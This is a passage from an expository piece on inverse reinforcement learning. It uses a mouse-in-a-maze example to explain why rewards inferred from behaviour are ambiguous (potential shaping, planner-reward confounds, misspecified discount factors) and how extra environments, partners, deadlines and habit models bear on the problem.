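| Leave the maze | −0.92 | +4.08 |

With V at 0, entering is more rewarding than staying in the cage, and leaving is less rewarding than staying in the maze, so the mouse seems to like the maze. With V at 5, entering has the lowest reward of any action and leaving has the only positive one, so the mouse seems to enter because it enjoys leaving. The mouse makes the same choices in both cases because raising V to 5 lowers the reward for entering by 4.5, and this is offset by the discounted value V gives to being inside.

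### What behaviour can and cannot settle

Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. It adds an amount Φ(s) tied to the current state and subtracts the discounted amount tied to the next one:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Shaping raises Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences between actions, and therefore the choices, stay the same. If the observer knows the discount factor and the dynamics, meaning where each action leads, two reward functions give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for economic models in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues. The "only if" part follows from the formula for r. Each reward function satisfies this formula with its own V, so subtracting one version from the other cancels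 log π and leaves only the terms in V.

Behaviour thus leaves one number per state undetermined. If a reward function for the labyrinth assigns a separate number to each of the 252 moves between neighbouring places, 127 of its 252 degrees of freedom remain undetermined, one for each state.

SWIRL's water map assigns mice a reward both for arriving at the port and for leaving it. Raising Φ at the port by 1 lowers the reward for arriving by γ and raises the reward for leaving by 1, without changing the predicted choices. The balance between the two rewards therefore partly reflects which of many equivalent solutions the fitting program reached.

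Inconsistent choices help the observer. If a mouse picks the worse action 20% of the time, the observer can use that rate to infer the size of the difference in Q, which would be impossible if the mouse always took the best action.

Some quantities are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that the difference in value to the agent between two policies is one of them, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, a mouse that stayed in the cage for ever would collect −16.1 under either column of the table, and a mouse that entered the maze at once and never left would collect −4.8. The observer can conclude that staying in the maze is worth 11.3 more to this mouse than staying in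 the cage, but not how much of that difference comes from entering the maze and how much from being inside it.

### A door that sticks

The two columns no longer match when the dynamics change. Suppose the maze door starts to stick, so that half of the mouse's attempts to enter leave it in the cage, and the mouse knows this. Solving for Q and V again gives different predictions for the two reward functions.

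With the V = 0 rewards, the mouse still tries to enter 80% of the time and leaves 40% of the time. These rewards make every place worth 0, so it doesn't matter where an action leads. In effect, the more often the mouse already does something, the more it likes doing it.

With the V = 5 rewards, attempts to enter fall to 59% and leaving falls to 6%. The mouse loses 4.72 on every attempt, even when it fails, so it loses 9.44 on average to get in and tries less often. Once inside, it could still gain 4.08 by leaving, but it would then lose 1.61 for every step it stayed in the cage, or lose more than before to get back in. The gap in value between the maze and the cage rises from 5 to 7.7, and the mouse mostly stays where it is.

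Both columns give the same predictions for some other changes to the apparatus. Van der Laan and colleagues show that rewards related by shaping also predict the same behaviour when the agent loses some of its options and nothing else changes. Suppose the door works but locks behind the mouse, so that it can never leave. Both columns predict that a mouse that knew this would enter on 69% of its steps. An observer can therefore predict the effect of removing an option without knowing the true rewards, but may not be able to predict the effect of changing where an option leads.

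The predictions for the sticking door also assume that the reward depends on the attempt, whether or not the agent gets through. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, as Cao and colleagues recount, that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment if its terms depend on the place the agent actually reaches. The V = 5 rewards could take this form. The penalty would still be 4.72 for a successful entry but only 0.22 for a failed one, and the predictions would return to 80% and 40%. As long as the door always works, every attempt is an entry, so we cannot tell from the record which form is right.

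### Scale, patience and actions never seen

The theorem assumes that we know how random the mouse's choices are. If λ measures that randomness, the formula becomes r = λ log π + V − γE[V], and doubling λ, V and all the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the scale by setting λ to 1, so a larger inferred reward could mean a stronger preference or fewer errors. The formula also assumes a particular pattern of errors, and the rewards would be even less certain if that pattern were unknown.

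The inferred reward also depends on the assumed discount factor, γ. The mouse in an earlier example picked the maze 80% of the time from either place, and with γ at 0.9 the reward for being in the maze was 1.54 higher than for being in the cage. The difference is ln 4/γ, so it rises to 2.77 with γ at 0.5. The reward arrives one step after the choice, so a less patient mouse must want the maze more to choose it as often.

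In a larger maze, γ can also change which places look rewarding. For place-only rewards, the choices determine γV up to a constant, so a smaller γ implies larger differences in V between places. Suppose that with γ at 0.9, the junction next to the water port has the same reward as the entrance, but its V is 3 higher because water is near. If the same choices are refitted with γ at 0.5, the junction's V becomes 5.4 higher than the entrance's, and its reward 2.4 higher. An observer who assumes too little patience will therefore infer rewards along the route to the water as well as at its end. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known, because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

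The formula also breaks down for an action that the mouse never takes, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. If a mouse visits a junction 100 times and never turns left, its true probability of turning left is probably below 3%. With V at 0, the reward for turning left could then be anything below about −3.5. If the mouse never visits a place, we have no information about the choices it would make there. A fitted map may still show a number for that place, but the number comes from the prior or penalty used in the fitting. We also have no information about whether the mouse would take a shortcut created by opening a wall, because it has never had the chance.

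### Adding a second environment

A second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity if the same rewards govern behaviour in both. The formula must then give the same r from both records:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The subscripts mark the two environments. There is one such equation for each action in each state, and each state has only two unknowns, V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the rewards in the same way.

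*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test arranges the coefficients of V₁ and V₂ in a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the number of unknowns. The matrix contains only the dynamics and the discount factors, so a researcher can check the design before testing any animals.

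The sticking door passes this test. With two places, there are four unknowns and four equations, three of which are independent. If the mouse still tried to enter 80% of the time and still left 40% of the time, the V = 0 rewards would be correct up to a constant. Rates of 59% and 6% would instead support the V = 5 rewards.

The spare equation partly checks the assumption that the motive stayed the same. If attempts fell to 59% but the mouse still left 40% of the time, no single reward function would fit both conditions, perhaps because the sticking door had frightened the mouse. But a change of motive could also happen to satisfy the equation, and the researcher would then mistake it for a fact about the original rewards.

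Small measurement errors can also change the inferred values. Suppose the V = 0 rewards are correct, but the researcher measures attempts at the sticking door as 79% instead of 80%. The equations that determine V would then make the maze worth 0.6 more than the cage, when the two are equally valuable. The researcher would need about 1,600 choices from the cage to reduce the standard error of that percentage to one point. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be too sensitive to such errors to be useful, even when they have a unique solution in principle.

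The method also depends on attaching rewards to attempts. If the mouse's rewards could depend on the place it reached, rewards shaped by that place would fit its behaviour equally well with every version of the door, so changing the dynamics again would not narrow them down.

Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated grid of 100 squares. The agent moved to a random neighbouring square, instead of in its chosen direction, on 40% of moves in one environment and 20% in the other. This pair of environments met the condition, and the recovered rewards matched the true ones up to a constant. Two agents with different discount factors in the same grid were also enough. That would be hard to arrange with mice, because the researcher would need animals with the same motives but different, known degrees of patience.

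Cao and colleagues cite an earlier result by Amin and Singh (2016) for agents that always choose the best action. An observer who watches such an agent in several suitably chosen environments can recover a place-only reward up to a constant and a scale. The scale remains unknown because the agent makes no errors from which to measure the strength of its preferences.

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward when the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose every action is worth 3 more to a mouse in the dark than in the light, and the lights follow a timer. The mouse cannot seek out the dark, so its choices never reveal the preference. Adding a second room with the lights off would solve this by letting the mouse choose between light and dark.

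Inferred rewards can predict behaviour in new conditions even when the true rewards cannot be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid where wind pushed the agent around, which made the rewards unidentifiable. After observing agents under four wind patterns, they still recovered rewards that led to optimal behaviour under a new pattern. The recovered rewards did not match the true ones, so this success would not have justified any claim about what the agents wanted.

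Observing an agent that faces a known deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. As the end approaches, the agent has less future to consider, and its choices depend more directly on immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can use this change to identify a reward function that stays the same over time, up to an added constant, if the observer knows what the final state is worth and the agent can take sufficiently varied routes. However, the agent must know when the end is coming, and a mouse may not know this if its session ends whenever somebody lifts the lid.

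### Changing the company

A partner is also part of an agent's environment, so changing partners can do some of the work of changing the maze. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that care about each other's rewards as well as their own. Each agent i acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

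where λᵢ is now the agent's level of altruism. A negative λᵢ describes an agent that wants others to do badly. The paper calls rᵢ the intrinsic reward, which here means only that it belongs to the agent itself. A chef might receive such a reward for each dish it delivers.

If the same two chefs always work together, an observer may not be able to tell whether one passes ingredients because it likes doing so or because it wants the other to succeed. A new partner changes both the results of the chef's actions and whose success the chef might care about. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each agent in two different groups determines the altruism levels exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant, if each pair of groups passes a rank test like the one for two environments. In the best case, one extra agent and three groups are enough.

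In a simulated kitchen with three chefs, their method had an altruism error of 0.076 with demonstrations from only one pair and 0.008 with demonstrations from all three, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error in the chefs' own rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016. Both versions received the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from the variety of partners. Regrouping mattered less in some other tests. In random three-player games, for example, another version of their method had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with several.

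The proof assumes that each agent already knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards all of them. The first assumption is more plausible for animals that have lived together than for strangers, which may change their behaviour as they get to know each other. A mouse that helped its sister and ignored a stranger would violate the second, and the method could produce a wrong explanation for the difference.

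### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

The methods so far assume a particular pattern of errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The researcher keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

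Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the surviving set, provided that its limit is correct. The new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set if its ε is small enough and it spends enough time on moves the others never made. Suppose that earlier mice between them used 100 of the labyrinth's moves, and that a new mouse devotes 20% of its discounted time to other moves. The theorem guarantees that the set shrinks if ε is below 0.2/100 = 0.002, on a scale where the rewards for all the moves add up to 1. The average reward on that scale is 1/252, or about 0.004, so the guarantee applies only if the mouse's behaviour is fairly close to optimal. A worse mouse might still shrink the set, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

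Kim and colleagues also proved that several flawed demonstrators can narrow the rewards even if none is close to optimal, as long as their behaviour covers enough possibilities, so beginners' mistakes could be useful. However, the demonstrators must share true rewards, and a reward that is equal everywhere can never be ruled out. These limits are an even bigger problem for animal studies, because a biologist cannot easily judge how far a mouse's behaviour is from optimal before knowing what it wants, whereas an engineer may be able to judge how good a human driver is.

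### Restricting the rewards

An observer with only one environment can still narrow the rewards by assuming something about their form, such as that they depend only on place. This assumption is testable, since no place-only reward fits the choices of the mouse that enters 80% of the time and stays 60% of the time. Cao and colleagues proved that when a place-only reward does fit, it is unique up to a constant if the layout links all the places, directly or through a chain. Two places are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same starting point.

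The labyrinth fails this condition if every step is a move to a neighbouring node. Each move takes the mouse between a node an even number of steps from the entrance and one an odd number away, so links never connect even nodes with odd ones. With γ at 0.9, an observer could add 0.9 to the reward of every even node and subtract 1 from that of every odd one without changing any predicted choice. The mouse would gain 0.9 at an even node and lose 1 at the next, and discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, so the two cancel. The problem disappears if the mouse can also stay where it is, as in the one-second steps of dynamic IRL, because staying links each node to its neighbours.

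Adversarial IRL also needs rewards that depend only on place. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's moves from the model's, and tries to separate reward from shaping in the process. Kang shows that this separation further requires fully predictable movement, a well-connected environment that the data cover, and training that reaches its exact ideal solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

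Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state instead. A classic study of when to replace bus engines included the cost of a new engine in its model, so the other rewards could be measured against that cost. Kang proves that fixing one action's reward in each state determines the rest.

A mouse offers no obvious anchor, and the inferred rewards depend on which one is chosen. If staying has a reward of 0 in both places, entering the maze must have a reward of +11.3 and leaving it −10.3. If moving has a reward of 0 in both directions, staying in the cage must have a reward of −1.1 and staying in the maze +0.1. Both solutions fit the 80% and 60% perfectly, so the same behaviour could be read as a strong desire to enter the maze or a mild aversion to the cage.

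Preferring sparse rewards, meaning those with the most zeros, does not decide between them because each has two zeros. Six different reward functions with two zeros fit this mouse's choices. Penalising the total size of the rewards would favour free movement, but only because its numbers are smaller. Sparsity is more informative when we have independent reason to expect few goals, as with a thirsty mouse and a single water port.

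Assuming that rewards depend on a short list of features can make them identifiable when observing behaviour in extra environments does not. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decided how much to invest while its productivity varied for reasons beyond its control. Observing the firm in two environments was not enough to identify its rewards. They became identifiable once the researchers assumed that profit was a weighted sum of three known quantities, but this conclusion depends on having chosen the right quantities.

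When rewards are built from weighted features, the fit can show which weights the data determine. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that the squared error in the weights, measured using the curvature of the fitting score around its best value, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded paths. More data do not help where the score is flat. For the mouse that picks the maze 80% of the time from either place, the score has a curvature of 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.13 per choice, when the gap between the two rewards changes, and exactly 0 when the same amount is added to both.

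For motives that change over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that finds the fewest reward switches consistent with a policy. In a grid of 25 squares with five true switches over 50 steps, the algorithm found all five when given the exact policy. When the policy was estimated from recorded paths, it needed 8 million paths to find all five reliably, and with 200,000 it found only about one. The algorithm assumes that motives change suddenly, so it cannot test whether they change suddenly or gradually. A slow drift would appear as a few jumps or as none.

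The alternative assumption in the same paper, that all the changing rewards are mixtures of a few fixed maps, predicted behaviour in new surroundings better. The researchers learned rewards for home and water in an open grid and then added barriers. The average log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour was −1.252 under the recovered rewards and −1.250 under the true ones, compared with −1.355 for dynamic IRL. The new method had an advantage because it received the exact policy, whereas dynamic IRL could handle only a much smaller set of demonstrations. The simulated agent also kept the same motives when the barriers appeared, which an experimenter cannot guarantee with a mouse.

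## Telling a motive from a belief, a limitation or a simple rule

A thirsty mouse reaches a junction in the labyrinth and turns left. It may want something that lies to the left. It may want water and wrongly believe that the port is on the left. Or it may have turned right at the last junction and tend to alternate its turns regardless of what lies ahead. All three explanations predict the same turn. An IRL program that assumes the mouse knows the maze and chooses soft-optimally allows only the first, so it will assign reward to the left branch or to something the branch leads to.

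Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most popular destinations for thirsty mice in a maze was the dead end diametrically opposite the water port, where there was nothing to drink. A mouse that had memorised the turns to the port and got only the first one wrong would end up there. A reward map fitted to these visits could show a second attraction at that dead end, when the mice may have been making a mistake on the way to the water.

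Potential shaping leaves rewards ambiguous even when the observer knows how the mouse chooses and what it believes. Without that knowledge, the rewards are much more ambiguous.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes the agent's skill, forgetfulness, biases and false beliefs. If π is the observed policy, a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour when

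p(R) = π

Every reward function is compatible with the policy π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. An observer who knows the policy perfectly but allows any planner therefore learns nothing about the rewards.

Three pairs fit any behaviour at all:

| Planner | Reward function | Implied motive |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the same habits whatever the rewards | 0 everywhere | The mouse wants nothing |
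| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the mouse does in each place, 0 for anything else | The mouse likes every turn for its own sake |
| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the mouse does in each place, 0 for anything else | The mouse dislikes everything it does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They also point out that the correct explanation always has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If a mouse plans well and wants water, its behaviour also fits a mouse that hates water and plans as badly as possible.

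A second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity, but it cannot rule out the mirror image, because in every maze the behaviour that earns the least under the reversed rewards also earns the most under the original ones. A changed maze can contradict a particular greedy pair, since a mouse that takes a newly opened shortcut abandons the turns that the pair rewarded. But if an observer treats the old and altered mazes as one larger set of states, a new greedy pair will fit the behaviour in both.

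### Why simplicity does not settle it

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. "The mouse wants water" seems simpler than a list of what it does at each junction. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

A program containing the simplest pair that fits the mouse can compute the mouse's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can convert that policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by attaching a reward of 1 to each action in it. The degenerate pair is therefore never more than a few lines longer than the simplest pair. The short program for finding water can generate the list of habits, so the list doesn't have to be written out. The mirror image adds only two minus signs.

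The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. In a contrived language, the right answer could have a one-symbol name and everything else a very long one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because a realistic planner for a person has to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part is a conjecture about people. A mouse's planner might be simpler, although it would still have to include what the mouse had learned by each point in the night.

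In practice, researchers judge simplicity by counting fitted numbers. By that standard, a model with a single reward at the water port is preferable to a table of 126 habits if both predict equally well. But the reward model needs only one number because the researcher chose the planner in advance, so the comparison is useful but cannot justify that choice.

### What else is known about the planner

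People routinely infer each other's motives and often agree, so they must be relying on more than simplicity. They also use what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. For animals, they might come from sources such as evolution and measurements of what the animal can do, and with people, researchers can also ask them about their motives.

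Evolution cannot rule out a mouse that hates water and plans as badly as possible. A species that avoided water would have died out, but natural selection acts on behaviour, and this mouse drinks exactly as much as a normal one. It is better dismissed as a matter of wording, since "reward" conventionally means whatever the behaviour tends to obtain. Evolution is more useful for judging which rewards are likely, such as water for a thirsty animal, though this use also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's, and that explaining biases as the best use of a limited brain in an ancestral environment seems extremely difficult in practice.

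Asking people what is rational provides useful evidence but not a definite answer, because their judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument for one side. The order of survey questions can also affect how people assess their own values.

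Measuring the planner directly is more promising, because an experimenter who knows the goal can infer from behaviour how the agent pursues it. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes an experiment in which people searched an irregular shape for a target that was present on half of the trials. They could see only the area within 6.5 degrees of where they were looking, and they had either one or two eye movements to find the target.

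A greedy searcher always looks next at the most promising place. A searcher who plans two looks together may start somewhere less promising if the two looks cover more of the shape. The researchers chose shapes for which the two strategies led to different places, and people looked where a planner would. Planning remained the better explanation after the researchers allowed for blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, a cost for long eye movements and the tendency of eye movements to fall short of their target.

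Using this planner to interpret free behaviour assumes that people plan the same way when nobody has set them a task. This assumption is safe for eyesight but less safe for how many steps ahead someone bothers to think.

### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

Most IRL studies assume a planner, such as soft-optimal choice with a particular discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in this assumption are harmless when the observer has unlimited data.

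An observer who assumes perfectly optimal choice has no protection against any error. If the observer instead assumes soft-optimal choice but gets the noise level wrong, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale but still rank every possible policy correctly.

One version of soft-optimal choice, the Boltzmann model, tolerates more mistakes about how the agent chooses. In this model, the agent's choices are noisy, but it evaluates each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. Suppose that a mouse picks the best exit 80% of the time and one of the others at random the rest of the time, however much better the best exit is. Inference with the Boltzmann model would get the strength of the mouse's preferences wrong but would still identify the best policy. The same is true for any choice rule that gives every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. A tendency to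 alternate turns breaks this condition, because the most likely turn then depends on the previous turn and not on which turn is best.

Maximum-entropy IRL lacks this broader protection. Its agent values variety in its future choices, so its most likely action may keep many options open rather than earn the most reward.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated reward functions. This result went against what Skalse and Abate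 had expected in 2022, when they left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct rankings.

For example, suppose a mouse enters the maze from its cage 80% of the time, stays in the maze 60% of the time and has a true discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.89 can still fit both percentages perfectly, so testing predictions in the same maze won't reveal the error. But the observer may overestimate the reward for every step that ends in the maze by 0.01 times the difference in value between the maze and the cage.

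If the maze is worth 5 more than the cage, the error is 0.05. A mouse with the true discount factor and the inferred rewards would enter 81% of the time and stay 61% of the time, which is close to the truth. If the maze is worth 500 more, the error is 5, and such a mouse would stay in the maze more than 99% of the time.

The second case requires a penalty of about 450 for entering the maze and a reward of about 499 for leaving it. Few biologists would find these values plausible, and a fit that penalises large rewards would avoid them. The theorem describes the worst case, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might make the result less severe. But the restricted set must still include the true rewards, which the observer does not know.

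They also prove that, for any standard soft-optimal model, two reward functions can rank policies in almost opposite orders and still produce arbitrarily similar behaviour. This is harmless in the simplest case, where a mouse that turns left 50.1% of the time and one that turns left 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences but behave almost identically. The distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, so researchers should report a preference's strength as well as its direction.

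### Wanting and believing in the same choice

When a mouse has a false belief about a maze, an observer who calculates where each action leads in the real maze is using the wrong dynamics, because the mouse plans according to where it believes each action leads.

Suppose a mouse turns left 80% of the time at a junction where only the chance of water on the left matters, and nothing that happens later does. The difference in value between left and right must be ln 4, or 1.39. The mouse may be sure of finding water worth 1.39, or it may think there is a 50% chance of water worth 2.77. A second choice can separate these explanations. If the mouse chooses visible water over nothing 94% of the time, the water is worth about 2.77, so the mouse thinks there is a 50% chance of water on the left. This works because the researcher knows what the mouse believes in the second choice and assumes that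 water is worth the same in both.

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart of IRL. Rawat and Rust describe its basic assumption as people maximising expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. If p̃(s′|s,a) is the probability that the agent gives to reaching s′, the usual formula for soft-optimal choice becomes

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

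If each action can have any reward, the beliefs cannot be recovered from this equation, because some set of rewards will make it true whatever beliefs the observer picks. The usual solution is to assume that the subject's beliefs match the real probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for a manager with years of records but doubtful for a mouse on its first night in a maze.

The alternative is to establish the rewards separately and then infer the beliefs. The mouse could again have the V = 5 rewards from the sticking-door example, which make entering the maze unpleasant and leaving it attractive. This time the door always works, but the mouse may not believe that.

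| Mouse's belief about the door | Tries to enter | Leaves the maze |
|---|---|---|
| It always works | 80% | 40% |
| It sticks a quarter of the time | 71% | 22% |
| It sticks half the time | 59% | 6% |

The observer has two percentages and one unknown belief, so they can estimate the belief from one percentage and check the estimate against the other. But if the rewards made the cage and the maze equally valuable, the mouse would try to enter just as often whatever it believed about the door. An observer can infer a belief from a choice only if the belief affects what the agent expects to gain. A mouse that kept using a working door would presumably stop believing that it sticks, so false beliefs are more plausible early in the night, or about places the mouse rarely visits.

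### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control estimates an agent's rewards and its beliefs about the world's dynamics at the same time. Ordinary IRL infers only the rewards and assumes the dynamics, while a related method, inverse optimal control, infers the agent's model of the dynamics from assumed rewards. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the idea to foraging, modelling animals as agents that act optimally under assumptions about the world that may be wrong.

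After Wu and colleagues (2020) used the approach for tasks with discrete choices, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended it to continuous movement. Their agent never sees the state of the world directly. It receives a noisy observation o and keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state. For a world with separate states, it would update the belief after each step by

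bₜ(s′) ∝ O(oₜ|s′) Σ T(s′|s,aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s)

where the sum runs over the previous states s. T is the agent's idea of how its actions change the world, and O is its idea of how reliable its senses are. The agent then takes the best action given its belief. A short list of numbers, θ, describes T, O and the agent's rewards. The experimenter knows the corresponding numbers for the real world, so a misbelief shows up as a difference between the two lists.

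Kwon and colleagues first trained a single neural network on simulated tasks with many different values of θ, so that it could supply a good action for any of them. This avoids solving a new decision problem for every guess at θ. The experimenter can record the agent's position and movements but not its observations or beliefs. The program therefore starts with a guess at θ and simulates 50 sequences of observations and beliefs that the agent might have had. It adjusts θ to make the recorded actions and the simulated observations more likely, then repeats the process with the new θ.

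One test of the method used a task called "catching fireflies". A target blinks briefly on the ground in a virtual environment, and the agent earns a reward if it travels there and stops close enough to where the target was. There are no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position from how the ground appears to move past. With records of 500 fireflies, each containing about 5 to 15 time points, the estimates closely matched the agent's true parameters.

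However, the agent was simulated, so the method recovered beliefs that the researchers had put there. The agent also belonged to the family of agents that the method searched. The result shows that the calculation can work when its assumptions hold, but not that it has found a false belief in an animal.

The task is well suited to separating beliefs from rewards because the two should cause different patterns of error. An agent that underestimates its own speed will overshoot, and by more when the firefly is further away. An agent that knows its speed but dislikes effort might stop at the near edge of the rewarded area, so its error would be about the same at every distance. These explanations would be harder to separate if the firefly were always at the same distance.

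Inverse rational control considers many possible planners instead of the single one in ordinary IRL, but it still assumes that the agent makes the best use of its beliefs. If an animal planned carelessly, the method could wrongly infer a false belief or an unusual reward.

### A hidden cost in a human experiment

Rothkopf and Hayhoe also describe an experiment in which people's behaviour revealed a motive that the experimenters had not set. Participants watched for an event that could happen at either of two places on a screen. The duration of events at each place was fixed within each block of 20 trials, but could differ between the two places. Participants gradually learned the durations and spent longer watching the place with the shorter events, which were easier to miss.

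With practice, people got better when events were short but slightly worse when events were long. They might have misjudged the durations, become bored or been saving effort.

The researchers started with a model of an ideal observer who, like people, judges longer intervals less precisely. They then added the natural variation in how long people hold their gaze, a penalty for each gaze switch between the two places, and the minimum time needed to take in what is there. The full model fitted best. On average, people accepted a 1.55% lower chance of detecting the event to avoid one gaze switch, and this figure was stable across people and conditions.

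The cost of looking back and forth explains why performance declined in the easy blocks. Once people knew that the events were long, they could look back and forth less often and miss only a few. The model then predicted, with no further free parameters, how behaviour would change during learning. It treated the participants as ideal learners, so it explained the decline without assuming that they held false beliefs.

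The researchers could separate the cost of switching gaze from beliefs and limitations because they controlled the durations and earlier studies had measured people's sense of time and eye movements. The experiment does not show why this cost exists. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing how it changes when the two places are further apart or when people do a mental task at the same time.

### Four turning rules

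Simple rules are a further alternative to motives, and the labyrinth offers a good test of them. Each junction is shaped like a T, with the stem leading towards the exit. Rosenberg and colleagues described the mice's turns while exploring with four probabilities:

- When the mouse arrives from the stem, how often does it go forward instead of turning back?
- If it goes forward, how often does it turn the opposite way from its last turn?
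- When it arrives along the bar, how often does it go forward instead of turning back?
- If it goes forward, how often does it turn into the stem instead of going straight on?

All four were higher than chance in both thirsty and well-watered mice. A mouse needs to remember only its last move to follow these rules. Going forward keeps it out of corridors it has just searched, and turning into the stem takes it towards other parts of the maze. A simulated animal that turns at random tends to get stuck among a few neighbouring dead ends.

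The researchers compared the rules with random turning and with a more detailed habit model, which predicts each turn from the mouse's current location and about three previous ones. The figures for visits to dead ends come from the mice that had no water in the maze.

| | Random turns | Four rules | Detailed habit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search efficiency, as a share of the mice's | 60% | 87% | No better than the four rules |
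| Uncertainty about each turn | 1.59 bits | About 1.46 bits | 1.24 bits |
| Variation in visits to dead ends explained | – | 51% | 66% |

The rules reproduce how the mice covered the maze much better than they predict single turns. They reduce uncertainty about the next turn only about a third as much as the detailed model does. They also cannot explain why the mice searched about 23% less efficiently in the second half of the night, unless the turning probabilities changed. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that efficient exploration doesn't require a long-term memory of places visited, but they do not rule out that the mice have one.

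The rules do show how a reward map could mislead. The mice visited the outermost dead ends 2.2 times as often as the innermost ones. A simulated mouse that followed the four rules, with no preference for any place, visited the outermost ones 1.97 times as often, so most of the apparent preference for the edge of the maze could be a side effect of how mice turn. An IRL fit might instead explain it by assigning a higher reward to the edge.

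A mouse can follow simple rules and still have a motive to explore. The researchers suggest that the rules may be innate, since tunnels are part of a mouse's natural environment, and a mouse could satisfy its curiosity by following them. The rules describe which way a mouse turns at a junction, but not why it left a cage with food and bedding to enter the maze. An inferred reward for exploring would therefore add most by explaining when mice enter the maze, how long they stay and when they leave. An "explore" map that mainly predicts turns would add less, because the rules already explain those.

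### Comparing a reward model with a habit model

Economists make a similar distinction between structural models, which are used to infer preferences, and reduced-form models, which only summarise behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that reduced-form models don't require assuming that people are rational. A habit model for mice doesn't require assuming rationality either, so it is a natural alternative to a reward model.

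For a fair comparison, both models need the same information. If the reward model can use the previous place or the time since the last drink, the habit model should have that information too. Otherwise the reward model may perform better because it has more information about the mouse's situation, and the researcher may attribute the advantage to the motive.

Both models must also be scored on the same decisions. Rosenberg and colleagues scored their model only at junctions and only while the mice were exploring. A mouse in a dead end can only turn round, and direct walks to the water or the exit are easy to predict, so including these moves would improve any model's average score. The IRL fits to the same mice included direct walks, so their scores cannot be compared with the 1.24 bits.

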